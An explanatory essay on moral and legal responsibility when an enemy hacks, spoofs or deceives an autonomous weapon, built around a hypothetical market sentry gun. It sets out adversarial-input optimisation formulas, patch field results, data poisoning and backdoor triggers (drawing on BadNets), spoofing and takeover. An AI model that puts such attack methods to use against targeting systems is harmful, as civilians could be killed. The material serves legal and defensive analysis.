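# When an enemy deceives or redirects an autonomous weapon: who is responsible for the harm

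## Background: autonomous weapons, responsibility and an example

Once a person has switched on an autonomous weapon, it finds and strikes targets without anyone choosing each one. Militaries already use such weapons, mostly against missiles, radars and warships, and are now extending them to more kinds of target and adding machine-learned recognition. An enemy can interfere with such a weapon by breaking into its controls, showing its cameras something misleading or corrupting the data its software relies on. The weapon may then kill civilians whom nobody on the deploying side meant to harm. People disagree about whether responsibility for those deaths lies with the enemy, with the deployer (the state, commanders and operators who fielded and activated the weapon), with both, or perhaps with nobody.

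### What makes a weapon autonomous

The definitions in common use are similar. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat the US Department of Defense's definition as standard: a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon still counts as autonomous if a supervisor can override it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law protecting people in war, explains how an autonomous weapon works in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The weapon carries a "target profile", a general description of what to strike, such as the heat signature or radar echo of a type of vehicle. It fires when its sensor readings match the profile. A landmine is the simplest example. Steering itself does not make a weapon autonomous under the ICRC's definition,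 so a drone that flies itself to a spot someone picked on a map does not qualify, though an enemy can still send it off course.

Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that people who use an autonomous weapon decide to use force in advance, based on assumptions about the circumstances when the weapon fires. They may not know the exact target, place or time. An enemy can use the time between the decision and the firing to make those assumptions false.

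States have also agreed on a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons systems. The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on these systems adopted it by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. New Vision's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) gives the number of countries as 128. The characterisation covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as the result, without a human operator intervening. On the last day of talks, the chair explained in another United Nations transcript that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for. The chair also distinguished between a specific group of targets that the attackers have chosen, such as one enemy formation, and a class of targets within which the system finds its own. A system that is given a class of targets still falls within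 the definition.

Lundgren and Wood find this too broad, because a weapon built to strike only objects can also kill, for example when debris from its targets falls where people live. They add that a weapon counts as autonomous if it would select and engage targets without human input *when properly functioning*. Without this qualification, the rules would stop covering a weapon that broke, just when it became most dangerous. They would also stop covering a weapon that an enemy had hijacked and was aiming by hand.

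None of this requires artificial intelligence, but a trained model adds a target profile that nobody wrote. An engineer sets the weight that will detonate a mine and can tell you what it is. For a camera-guided gun, engineers collect many labelled pictures of people with and without rifles, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers fit the labels. The model then sorts new images by whatever patterns worked on the old ones, which may not be features a person would use. Researchers at MIT 3D-printed a turtle that looked ordinary to people, but Google's image classifier labelled it a rifle, even when they rotated and flipped it. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, describes the experiment in the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024).

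An adaptive weapon is one whose target recognition or behaviour is learned from data and may keep changing after an army has fielded it. Sometimes engineers retrain the model between missions on footage from the field. In other designs, the weapon would update itself while it operates.

Lawyers object mainly to weapons that update themselves. Lundgren and Wood argue that nobody can adequately test a weapon that may alter its own programming in use. Fielding one would therefore break both the duty to review new weapons (Article 36) and the ban on weapons that nobody can direct at a military target (Article 51) in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the rules protecting civilians. They exclude learning from their definition of autonomy because including it would make every autonomous weapon illegal by definition. The ICRC likewise thinks that weapons whose learning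 changes what they strike after an attack has begun would probably be indiscriminate by nature. Under the UN group's earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters through real-time learning without human intervention.

These objections mostly don't apply to retraining between missions, provided someone tests each new version. The draft calls for a review of changes that significantly affect targeting. But corrupted data can also reach the weapon through this retraining, with an officer's approval.

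### Four meanings of "responsible"

Calling someone responsible for a death can mean that the person caused it. In a loose sense, the commander who switched on the gun, the engineer who designed it and the people who mined the metal all caused the death. Law and ordinary morality use a narrower sense, in which certain later events break the causal link between a person's earlier act and the harm.

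Responsibility can also mean that the person deserves blame because they did wrong without an excuse. A person can deserve blame for intending the death or for causing it through carelessness. Carelessness matters most for deployers, since they usually do not intend such deaths.

A commander can deserve a good deal of blame without being criminally liable. To convict, a court must find that a particular person committed a defined crime with the state of mind that the crime requires. Davey (2016), in *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?*, an article on the work of the philosopher Peter Asaro, writes that prosecutors in a war crimes case must show that the accused acted intentionally. That is somewhat too strict, since some courts have accepted recklessness, but ordinary carelessness is usually not enough.

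Lastly, a person or a state may owe repair, such as compensation, medical care or an apology, even if they are not to blame. Davey mentions that Volvo planned to accept strict liability for its self-driving cars, which means paying for accidental harm whether or not the company was at fault. In war, by contrast, Asaro says that a military can sue the supplier of a bad product, but the person whom the weapon wrongly struck has "no real legal recourse". States have their own obligations when they breach international law, and Boulanin and colleagues treat this state responsibility separately from the criminal responsibility of individuals. So a state might owe repair for deaths even if no officer could be tried for them.

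### The responsibility gap and the reply to it

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this worry the "responsibility gap" in 2004. Matthias argued that people can fairly answer for a machine only as far as they can control it and predict what it will do, and that they can do neither with machines that learn from experience. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in 2007. The programmers could not foresee the act, the commander did not choose the victim, and punishing the machine makes no sense, so there may be nobody to answer for a killing that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. Asaro adds that commanders feel less responsible for what weapons do as the weapons grow less predictable. That is a separate problem, since a commander can feel free of blame and still deserve it. Enemy interference takes still more control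 away from the deployer, but it also supplies an obvious culprit.

Defenders of the no-gap argument hold that some human is always fairly answerable for what an autonomous weapon does. They can start from a premise that Lundgren and Wood regard as settled, that machines execute processes and never make decisions in the morally relevant sense. The ICRC draws the natural inference that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. Defenders must then add that whoever activates a weapon knows, or ought to know, that it may strike the wrong person, and that someone who takes that risk with other people's lives must answer for the outcome. The UN group's draft states the conclusion, that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", but gives no argument for it. The step from taking the risk to answering for the outcome looks weak. Under the draft, people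 are accountable for their *decisions* about these weapons, and a commander can answer for the decision to switch on a gun without being to blame for every death that follows, least of all one that an enemy engineered.

### Three rules that protect civilians

Three rules in the law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, apply to every version of the problem. The rule of distinction requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An attacker can break this rule by aiming at civilians or by using a weapon that cannot be aimed at a specific target. The ICRC considers autonomous weapons that target people difficult, if not impossible, to reconcile with distinction. A person's status can change in seconds, through surrender or a wound, and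 a fixed target profile is poorly suited to detecting such changes.

Proportionality applies when the target is lawful but civilians are nearby. The attacker must not go ahead if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Lawyers judge this by what the attacker could expect beforehand, so a high death toll does not by itself prove a breach. This matters a great deal when an enemy deceives or redirects a weapon in a way the attacker did not expect.

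The third rule requires precautions in attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, keep harm to civilians as low as they can, and give warning where circumstances permit. "Feasible" means practicable at the time, so the duty grows with what the attacker knows and can do.

All three rules apply mainly to an "attack", which Additional Protocol I defines as an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. It is fairly clear when a soldier with a rifle begins an attack, but less clear when a gun is switched on in the morning and fires in the afternoon, and the ICRC acknowledges that views diverge. The ICRC holds that each strike on a person or object is an attack that begins when the weapon is activated, because that is the last point at which a human can judge whether the strike would be lawful. It concludes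 that commanders must assess in advance every strike the weapon could make, "whoever or whatever may trigger" it, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC also lists hacking, deceptive countermeasures and spoofing (feeding a weapon false signals that it accepts as real) among the reasons why these weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime. On that view, commanders must consider an enemy's tricks, though how many they could reasonably foresee is a separate question.

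### A sentry gun beside a market

Kwik's Lieber Institute article opens with a fictional massacre. An army called Alpha occupies a small town and guards it with AI-powered sentry guns, which have never misidentified a villager as a soldier. One day the guns kill dozens of people coming home from the market, all of them holding turtle figurines that a vendor gave away. Alpha withdraws the guns and learns, after weeks of investigation, that its opponent, Beta, had printed the turtles with a pattern that made the guns' software classify them as rifles.

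A simplified version is easier to vary. A deployer holds a town and has mounted one sentry gun over the road between the market and a supply depot. The gun fires on anyone near the depot whom its trained model classifies as carrying a rifle. Its commander has read the test reports, which were good, and switches it on every morning. It makes no mistakes for a year, then kills twelve unarmed shoppers on a market day. In each case below, the commander and the victims are the same, and only the enemy's actions differ.

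In the takeover version, enemy hackers break into the gun's control link, lock the commander out and aim the gun at the shoppers. The model plays no part in choosing the victims.

In the bag version, the enemy's agents hand out free shopping bags printed with a pattern that the model classifies as a rifle, because they want the gun to shoot whoever carries one. They don't tamper with the gun, so it works exactly as it did before.

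In the blinding version, the enemy shines lasers into the gun's cameras so that its fighters can slip past. The enemy has not chosen any victims and does not know how the gun will respond to degraded images. The model keeps classifying them and misclassifies umbrellas and rolled carpets as rifles.

In the poisoning version, the enemy interferes weeks before market day. The deployer retrains the model every month on footage from the road, and the enemy has gained access to the stored footage and relabelled pictures of people pushing handcarts as pictures of armed men. An officer approves the updated model after the usual tests, which happen not to include any handcarts. On market day, the weapon kills shoppers who are pushing handcarts.

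A fifth version, the guard version, serves as a control. It replaces the machine with a soldier who has a rifle at the same post. The enemy forges a radio message in the voice of the soldier's headquarters, warning that gunmen dressed as shoppers are about to rush the depot. The soldier sees a crowd coming with long parcels and opens fire. Armies have long had to deal with tricked sentries, so people's judgements about this case are probably steadier than their judgements about guns and printed bags. Anyone who would excuse the deployer for the guard but condemn it for the gun needs to give a reason for the difference. One possible reason is that a guard can hesitate at the sight of a child. Another is that a guard who fires too readily can carry some of the blame personally. Kwik asks much the same about a human operator misled by corrupted software, namely whether it was reasonable to follow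 the software's advice and how far the enemy could foresee that the operator would.

The ICRC would object to the gun even if no enemy interfered with it, because it targets people. The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit such weapons, but none exists yet. According to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), states agreed in November 2026 to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, which is well short of the binding ban that many had sought. For now, the gun's legality depends on the general rules and on how its commander uses it.

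The market example raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the enemy's act makes the enemy solely responsible for the twelve deaths, or whether the deployer is also responsible. The second is whether it was wrong to field the gun at all, even if no one had been hurt. Suppose the commander had left the control link on its factory password. The hackers who took over the gun might still be solely responsible for the killings, but the commander would have done wrong as soon as the gun was fielded. Now suppose the deployer had tested the gun against every trick then known, and the enemy invented a new one. Fielding the gun may then not have been wrong, but whether the deployer owed the families anything would still be an open question.

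## Ways an enemy can manipulate a weapon, and how much each lets it choose

The hackers who take over the sentry gun choose all twelve of its victims, while the fighters who only blind its cameras don't choose any. Most methods fall between these two. How much the enemy can choose depends mainly on which part of the weapon it exploits and how much it already knows about that part.

An enemy that could choose a weapon's victims may not care who they are. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) sorts enemies' aims by whether they want the weapon to overlook a real target (a false negative) or strike something that isn't a target (a false positive). Some enemies would want the weapon to hit the deployer's own troops. Others would want it to hit civilians, because the deaths turn people against the deployer. But an enemy that only wants to draw fire away from its tanks doesn't mind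 whether the weapon hits a bus or a tree. Kwik gives an example from the Second World War, when the British used false intelligence reports to deceive Germany, which then bombed civilian neighbourhoods. The British presumably just wanted the bombs to miss their intended targets.

### Jamming and satellite-navigation spoofing

Jamming gives the enemy the least choice. A jammer drowns out a signal that the weapon relies on, such as the radio link to its operator or the satellite signals it uses to navigate. The enemy needs a transmitter within range but no access to the weapon, and the interference lasts only while the transmitter is on. The weapon's designers determine how it responds. Some drones land or turn back when they lose a signal. Others fly on using inertial sensors, which estimate position from the drone's own movements and grow less accurate the longer they go without correction.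 A drone carrying explosives may come down in a place that neither side chose. The lasers in the blinding version of the market example do much the same to a camera.

Operators usually notice jamming quickly because the signal disappears. Noticing it may not help if the lost signal was their only way to call the drone back.

Spoofing gives the enemy more control. A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of faint signals. Most civilian signals carry no proof of who sent them, so a receiver may accept a stronger counterfeit. Encryption makes military signals much harder to fake. Suppose a drone is flying towards a depot, and false signals place it 2 km north of its true position. The autopilot corrects to the south, and the drone arrives 2 km south of the depot. An enemy that knows the intended target can therefore choose roughly where the drone ends up,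 but one that doesn't can only push it off course.

An enemy who diverts a drone chooses where it goes, but if the drone then searches for vehicles on its own, its target profile determines which of the vehicles there it strikes. Deployers can detect spoofing by comparing the satellite position with inertial sensor readings or with the terrain below. A sudden jump in position is easier to detect than a slow drift.

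### Decoys

A decoy works by matching the weapon's target profile. Leys (2020), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, describes the Israeli Harpy drone, which searches for radar or radio emissions and dives onto the source. An enemy could choose where such a drone dives by setting up a transmitter that imitates a radar. If it put the transmitter on a block of flats, it would be choosing the residents as victims. The enemy would need a rough idea of the target profile but no access to the drone, and it would have to place the decoy before the drone arrived.

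When a decoy fools the drone, the drone is working as its designers intended. A good decoy might well fool a person too, so of these methods it is the closest match to the forged radio message in the guard version. A second kind of sensor can expose some decoys, since an inflatable tank may look right to a camera but gives off no engine heat. A weapon that relies on one kind of signal can't check it against another.

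### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input makes a trained model misclassify something that a person would usually get right. The enemy doesn't need access to the weapon, but it must know the model or be able to train a similar one to work out which patterns will mislead the weapon's model.

The standard formula treats this as an optimisation problem. Let *x* be an image, *y* its correct label and *f* the model. The loss *L* is a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct label. During training, engineers adjust the model to make the loss small. An attacker leaves the model alone and adds a change *δ* to the image to make the loss large:

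maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

Here ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the change and *ε* is the limit on it, often so small that a person sees no difference. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version in which *δ* can come from any permitted set of changes. An attacker using a printed patch can change the pixels inside it as much as the printer allows, but cannot change the rest of the scene.

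Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect because it has so many pixels. A very simple model might multiply each of 100,000 pixel values by either +0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by 10. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically changing the total by about 0.03. Real models are more complicated, but small coordinated changes can add up in them too.

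The formula above produces any error at all. To force a chosen error, the attacker picks a target label *y*ₜ and makes the model assign it as much probability as possible:

maximise log *P*(*y*ₜ | *x* + *δ*), subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

An enemy that wants to hide its fighters from the sentry gun needs only the first kind, because the gun will hold its fire whether it classifies them as shrubs or as dogs. To make the gun shoot shoppers, the enemy has to cause one particular wrong classification, "rifle".

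The MIT researchers who made the turtle described earlier were after a chosen error. Adversarial images of the time often stopped working when someone tilted them or changed the lighting. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, got round this by optimising over many simulated views at once, with different distances, rotations, lighting, camera noise and printing errors:

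maximise the average over *t* of [log *P*(*y*ₜ | *t*(*x*′)) − *λ* · *d*(*t*(*x*′), *t*(*x*))]

Each *t* is one simulated view, *x* is the object's original surface pattern and *x*′ is the altered one. The distance *d* measures how different the two look, and *λ* sets how heavily to penalise a visible difference.

The researchers chose the target label, "rifle", at random. They then printed the turtle and took 100 photos of it from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photos, something else that was wrong in 16, and a turtle in 2. A baseball meant to be classified as an espresso was labelled an espresso in 59, something else that was wrong in 31, and a baseball in 10. The classifier labelled the unaltered versions correctly every time. The researchers could therefore cause an error more reliably than they could control which error it was.

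They also had advantages that an enemy might not have. They had full access to the model, including how its output changed with every pixel. The model also only had to name the main object in a photo, whereas a sentry gun first has to find people in a busy street.

A detector is a model that finds objects in a scene, draws a box around each one and scores how likely it is that something is there. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) tried to hide people from a detector with a patch about 40 cm square. When they added the patch digitally to photos of pedestrians, the share of people the detector found fell from 100% to 26%. A patch of random noise reduced it only to 87%, so the pattern caused most of the effect.

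Some of their patches instead lowered the score for the label "person", which tended to make the detector report a different object. One patch, which looked a bit like a teddy bear, was detected as one. The researchers also filmed people holding a printed patch. It seemed to work well when held in the right place, but the researchers didn't measure how often it worked. The patches worked poorly against detectors with a very different design.

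### How well these attacks work outdoors

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, printed patches designed to hide cars from a detector. They put some patches on car roofs and laid others as strips on the ground around a car, then filmed the cars from a building at a height of 40 m and from a drone at 60 m. The detector reported a car if its score was at least 0.5. Strips around one car lowered its score from 0.914 to 0.288, and roof patches lowered the scores of two cars from above 0.9 to 0.315 and 0.396.

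*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) tabulates averages, rather than individual examples, from Du and colleagues' field measurements. On the side street below the building, roof patches cut the detector's scores to between 20% and 34% of normal, whether the car was moving or parked. Ground strips cut them to 43% and 75%. In the car park, where the drone was filming, a roof patch cut the score to 21% of normal in shade, but only to 51% and 75% in direct sun. At 75% of normal, the detector would usually still find the car.

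Woo and Lee's own digital tests gave the opposite ranking. Strips lowered scores by 86% on average, and roof patches by 73%. Woo and Lee suggest that strips depend on precise alignment with the car, which is easy on a computer but hard on a road. When they added simulated rain, fog, snow and changes of light to the test images, the reductions shrank to 78% and 64%. Even without a patch, though, these conditions lowered the detector's average precision, a measure that counts both missed and false detections, from 56% to 34%.

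The field test that casts the most doubt on these patches is *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), from RAND, a US research organisation. The researchers drove a Jeep around rough terrain while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 m). They assumed the attacker had complete knowledge of all three detectors. In computer tests, the patches cut detection to nearly zero. Outdoors, the printed patches stopped working when the drone rose above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer make out the pattern. The researchers estimate that at realistic surveillance distances a patch might have to be the size of a football field.

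Du and colleagues' patches worked from above 100 feet, so that height isn't a universal limit. The tests used different cameras, patches and detectors, and whether a patch works probably depends mainly on how many of the camera's pixels it fills.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that hiding is hard to keep up. They calculate that even if a patch worked 99% of the time, a detector watching video would still find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. This seems to treat each frame as a fresh attempt, which overstates the detector's chances, since neighbouring frames look almost the same. Having many frames helps an enemy that wants to draw fire, because a gun might fire after a brief run of frames that look like a rifle, whereas a hidden vehicle has to stay hidden in nearly every frame.

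None of these outdoor tests tried to make a detector see a weapon that wasn't there. Zhang and colleagues left that to future work. The turtle is still the best evidence that the bag version could work, and a crowded road would be a much harder setting. But a sentry gun is in some ways easier to fool than a drone, because its camera stays in one place, shoppers walk close to it, and the enemy can study the view in advance.

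How much the enemy must know about the model is less clear. Zhang and colleagues trained a small image classifier that was right 73% of the time. An attacker with full knowledge of the model cut its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who knew neither the design nor the training data, and had to train a substitute, still cut it to 18%. But these attacks altered the images digitally, and any error counted as a success. Wang and colleagues tried a patch made for one car detector on a much smaller one, which they had trained on images of the site. The patch lowered the average score only from 0.66 to 0.55, still above the usual threshold for reporting a car.

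### Defences and their limits

Defences against patches have improved. Wang and colleagues used most of Du and colleagues' 843 images of the side street for training, then put printed patches on car roofs. A detector not trained on the street images gave the cars an average score of 0.01, and one with ordinary extra training on those images gave them 0.38, so both would usually miss the car. ARMOR, their new training method, raised the score to 0.75. It blacks out the background in training images so that the model has to learn from the cars themselves, and pastes patches of random noise onto the cars so that the model learns to recognise a car with something on its roof.

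Some other results would worry a weapons designer. The most effective digital patch designed specifically against ARMOR lowered its average score to 0.48. With motion blur, ARMOR scored only 0.65 for cars without patches, against 0.95 for the detector with ordinary extra training. An early version also reported many cars that weren't there, until the researchers added a training stage that included normal images. The same kind of error in a sentry gun could kill someone.

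Experts disagree about whether anyone can fix the weaknesses these attacks exploit. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, warn that no patch is available for adversarial inputs or poisoning, because both exploit inherent weaknesses of deep learning. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues argue that once a deployer has detected a particular attack, updating the model against it is often trivial. They tested this with simulated radar images in which metal reflectors obscured military vehicles. The reflectors cut the detector's average precision from 57% to 32%, and retraining brought it back to 56%.

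Both sides can be right, because fixing one trick doesn't stop an enemy from finding another. Unless testers find the new trick first, the deployer learns about it only after it has worked. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a countermeasure takes days to weeks to develop and a software update then takes hours. Noticing the attack could take any length of time, depending on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts.

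They also recommend combining several kinds of sensor, since a printed pattern that misleads a camera has no effect on radar. But several sensors can fail together even without an enemy. Their example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. It had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times and discarded the record of the pedestrian's movements each time.

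An explanation of the model's output may not help either. Amoroso and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck. The model still recognised the truck, but the explanation pointed only to the cloudy sky.

### Poisoning and backdoors

In poisoning, the enemy corrupts the data a model is trained on, so it needs access to that data but not to the weapon. Kwik points out that this can be easier than expected, because developers download public data without checking it and pay outsiders to label images. The Pentagon, for example, has used gig workers to label data for drones. An enemy can also leave corrupted data online and wait for a careless developer to collect it.

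Poisoning lets the enemy choose a category of victim but gives it little control over timing. In the market example, the enemy can make the gun shoot at people with handcarts, but it doesn't know who will push one past the depot, or when. The poisoned model also has to pass the deployer's tests. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) describe earlier research in which corrupting 10% of the training data made a model misclassify one type of input 99% of the time. They expect ordinary testing to catch such a model because it would do badly on normal examples. The model in the handcart attack passes because the tests happen to contain no handcarts.

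If a weapon keeps learning in the field, the enemy may be able to manipulate it by staging events in front of its sensors, without touching any files. Gu and colleagues mention a precedent in computer security, a program called Autograph that learned to recognise the signs of an attack as it ran. Researchers found that they could teach it signs that also matched harmless traffic. In the same way, fighters might keep shooting from behind handcarts until the gun learned to associate handcarts with gunmen. This would be slow and imprecise, but hard to detect, because the deployer tested an earlier version of the model.

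A backdoor gives the enemy more precise control. The enemy trains the model to behave normally until a trigger appears in its input, then give an answer the enemy chose. Gu and colleagues imagine a customer who pays someone else to train a model and accepts it only if it does well enough on a private set of test images. A backdoored model can pass because the test images don't contain the trigger. Kwik describes one of their tests, on handwritten digits, in which adding a single pixel in the corner was enough to make the model give the attackers' chosen answer.

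They also built a backdoor into a model that reads US road signs. The model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the stop sign carried a trigger, such as a yellow Post-it note. On normal signs, its accuracy fell by less than 1%. The researchers then retrained the model to read Swedish signs, and the trigger still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average, though this test counted errors of any kind rather than one chosen error. Retraining doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, so an army that downloads a model and adapts it could end up with a backdoor in its own system.

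An enemy that had backdoored a sentry gun could target one person by getting the trigger onto that person's clothes, and could choose when to do it. Kwik adds that an army may use the same model in many weapons, so one backdoor could give an enemy brief control of a whole fleet. These are extrapolations from Gu and colleagues' experiments with digits and road signs, as they didn't test a weapon.

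### Takeover

Taking over the weapon gives the enemy the most choice, since hackers who control it can aim it at anyone within range. They can get in through the onboard software or the control link. A commander who loses control will notice, though perhaps not before the weapon fires. Noticing could take longer if the hackers also make the commander's screen look normal.

Breaking into a weapon's systems is difficult, but an enemy that manages it may have little reason to use printed patterns. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) says that adversarial attacks from academic research may fail in real-world conditions, and that an attacker who already has access will often find it more practical to hack the AI component by ordinary means. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter on testing AI for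 the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. Cyber defence helps against stolen training data and tampered models, but it can't stop an enemy from working out a pattern on its own model and printing it on a shopping bag.

The last column of this table is only a rough estimate because the experiments above mostly measured whether an attack worked, and seldom whether anyone would notice it.

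| Kind | Access the enemy needs | When it acts | Choice of victim | Chance that the deployer detects it before harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | None, but a transmitter within range | While the weapon operates | None | High, though perhaps too late to recall the weapon |
| Satellite-navigation spoofing | None, but a transmitter within range | While the weapon navigates | An approximate place, if the enemy knows the intended target | Fair with a second way to navigate, low without one |
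| Decoys | None, but some knowledge of the target profile | Before the weapon arrives | A place, and so whoever is there | Fair with several kinds of sensor, low with one |
| Adversarial inputs | None to the weapon, but knowledge of its model or a similar one | Designs the pattern beforehand, shows it during use | Whoever carries or wears the pattern, if the chosen error works | Low the first time, better once the deployer knows the pattern |
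| Poisoning before fielding | Training data or labels | Weeks or years before | A category of people or objects | Fair if tests include that category, low if not |
| Poisoning through learning in the field | None, but the ability to stage what the sensors record | Gradually, during use | A category, imprecisely | Low unless someone tests every update |
| Backdoor | Training data or the training process | Plants it before fielding, triggers it at any time | A particular person or object, and the moment | Very low until the enemy uses the trigger |
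| Takeover | The control link or onboard software | While the weapon operates | Anyone within the weapon's reach | Fair if the operators lose control, lower if the hackers fake the display |

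## The argument that the enemy's deliberate act breaks the link

If hackers take over the sentry gun and fire it at twelve shoppers, most people would say the hackers killed them, even though the commander had switched the gun on. Lawyers call the hackers' action an intervening act, a later act by another person that is said to break the link between an earlier act and a harm. A deployer would like to make the same argument about every kind of manipulation, from the printed bags to the relabelled footage.

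### The voluntary intervention principle

Simester (2017), in *Causation in (Criminal) Law*, describes a man who, after an argument, beats another unconscious and leaves him in a dangerous part of the city, where he will die unless someone treats his injuries. A member of a rival gang finds him first and deliberately shoots him dead. Under the criminal law of England and similar countries, only the gang member has killed him, even if the man who beat him foresaw that something like this would happen.

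The best-known statement of the rule comes from *Causation in the Law*, by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. *Accountability and Intervening Agency* (Bazargan-Forward, 2016) quotes it as the voluntary intervention principle. A second person's free, deliberate and informed act normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility if the two are not acting in concert. The second person must also either intend the harm that happens or be reckless about it, which means knowingly running an unreasonable risk of it.

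The principle covers criminal responsibility, and courts that award compensation often don't follow it. Simester mentions an English case in which a decorator went out for two hours and left the front door of a client's house unlocked. A thief walked in and stole some of the client's belongings. The thief acted freely and knowingly, but the decorator still had to pay for the loss.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the law* (2001), Honoré explains why another person's choice should make so much difference, starting with credit rather than blame. When a student passes an exam, parents, teachers, doctors and whoever paid the fees may all have made it possible, but we think of the success as the student's. Honoré argues that if outcomes belonged equally to everyone who contributed to them, people would lose their sense of who they are.

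Bazargan-Forward quotes Sanford Kadish, an American scholar of criminal law, as holding the bolder view that in criminal law voluntary actions "cannot be said to be caused". If so, the beating didn't cause the gang member to shoot, and nobody can trace the death through the decision to shoot to the first man. Kadish thought this way of assigning blame was deeply ingrained, but admitted its origin was "a bit mysterious".

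The philosopher Alan Gewirth turned the idea into a moral principle. In his example, described in Pomona College's *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022), terrorists threaten to blow up a city unless a man called Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth holds that Abrams must refuse, and that if the city is destroyed, the terrorists, not Abrams, are responsible for the deaths. Under his principle of the intervening action, a person loses moral responsibility for a harm if someone else acts between that person's conduct and the harm, knows the relevant circumstances, and either intends the harm or recklessly causes it. His reason is that the second person's act is the more direct cause of the harm and is sufficient for it as it actually occurs.

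A deployer who wants to escape blame as well as prosecution needs something like Gewirth's version. Green (2007), in *Gewirth's absolutism*, shows problems with it by changing the story in two ways. In the first, the terrorists demand something much less important and Abrams still refuses. The principle would still clear him completely, which seems wrong if he could have saved a city by meeting a minor demand. In the second, Abrams gives in and tortures his mother to death. Because he acts deliberately and with full knowledge, the principle would make him solely responsible for her death and clear the terrorists who forced him into it.

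Abrams also differs from a deployer because he only refuses to do something and the terrorists bring their own bomb, whereas the deployer in the market example brought the gun.

### The case for the deployer

Applied to the market, the argument runs as follows:

1. The enemy acted freely, deliberately and with knowledge of the relevant facts.
2. The enemy intended the shoppers' deaths or recklessly courted them.
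3. The enemy and the deployer were not acting together.
4. The enemy acted after the deployer did.
5. An act that meets these four conditions relieves whoever acted earlier of responsibility for the harm.
6. So the deployer is not responsible for the shoppers' deaths.

The first four premises are clearly true in the takeover version, and the third is true in every version. In the bag version, the enemy's agents also know what they are doing and want the people who carry the bags to die. In the poisoning version, the enemy can't tell which shoppers will die, but this hardly matters, because someone who throws a grenade into a crowd can't tell who will die either.

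In the blinding version, the fighters act deliberately, but they don't know how the gun will respond to their lasers, and they don't intend the deaths. Whether they are reckless depends on what they believe. They knowingly run the risk if they saw the gun fire wildly the last time someone dazzled it, but not if they expect a blinded gun to hold its fire. The same goes for an enemy that jams or spoofs a drone only to make it miss.

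A looser wording of the principle would help the deployer here. du Bois-Pedain (2021), in *Novus Actus and Beyond*, cites a version of Hart and Honoré's rule in which the second person need only intend to exploit the situation the first has created. The fighters arguably do exploit a weakness in the gun. But if that were enough to clear the deployer, there might be nobody to answer for the deaths when the fighters neither intended them nor knew of the risk. The stricter wording avoids this because it clears the deployer only when the enemy is seriously at fault.

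It is also doubtful that the fighters act freely in the required sense, because they need lasers only to stop the gun from shooting them. Michael Moore, a legal philosopher who criticizes the principle, writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry, *Causation in the Law*, that courts require the intervening person not to be acting under threat or on a motive that the first person supplied. Courts have applied this thinking to people who shoot back. Du Bois-Pedain describes cases in which a suspect uses a hostage as a shield and a police officer fires and kills the hostage. The officer fires deliberately and may have to pay damages for negligence, but the suspect is still a cause of the death in criminal law. The comparison with the fighters isn't exact, since the suspect was committing a crime and an army may lawfully guard a depot, but it makes it harder for the deployer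 to present the fighters' act as independent of its own.

Gewirth's reason for the principle is that the second person's act is sufficient for the harm. That is true only of the takeover, where the hackers do everything else themselves once they control the gun. Handing out printed bags isn't sufficient for anyone's death, because a bag is harmless unless a loaded gun classifies it as a rifle. Relabelling a picture isn't sufficient either.

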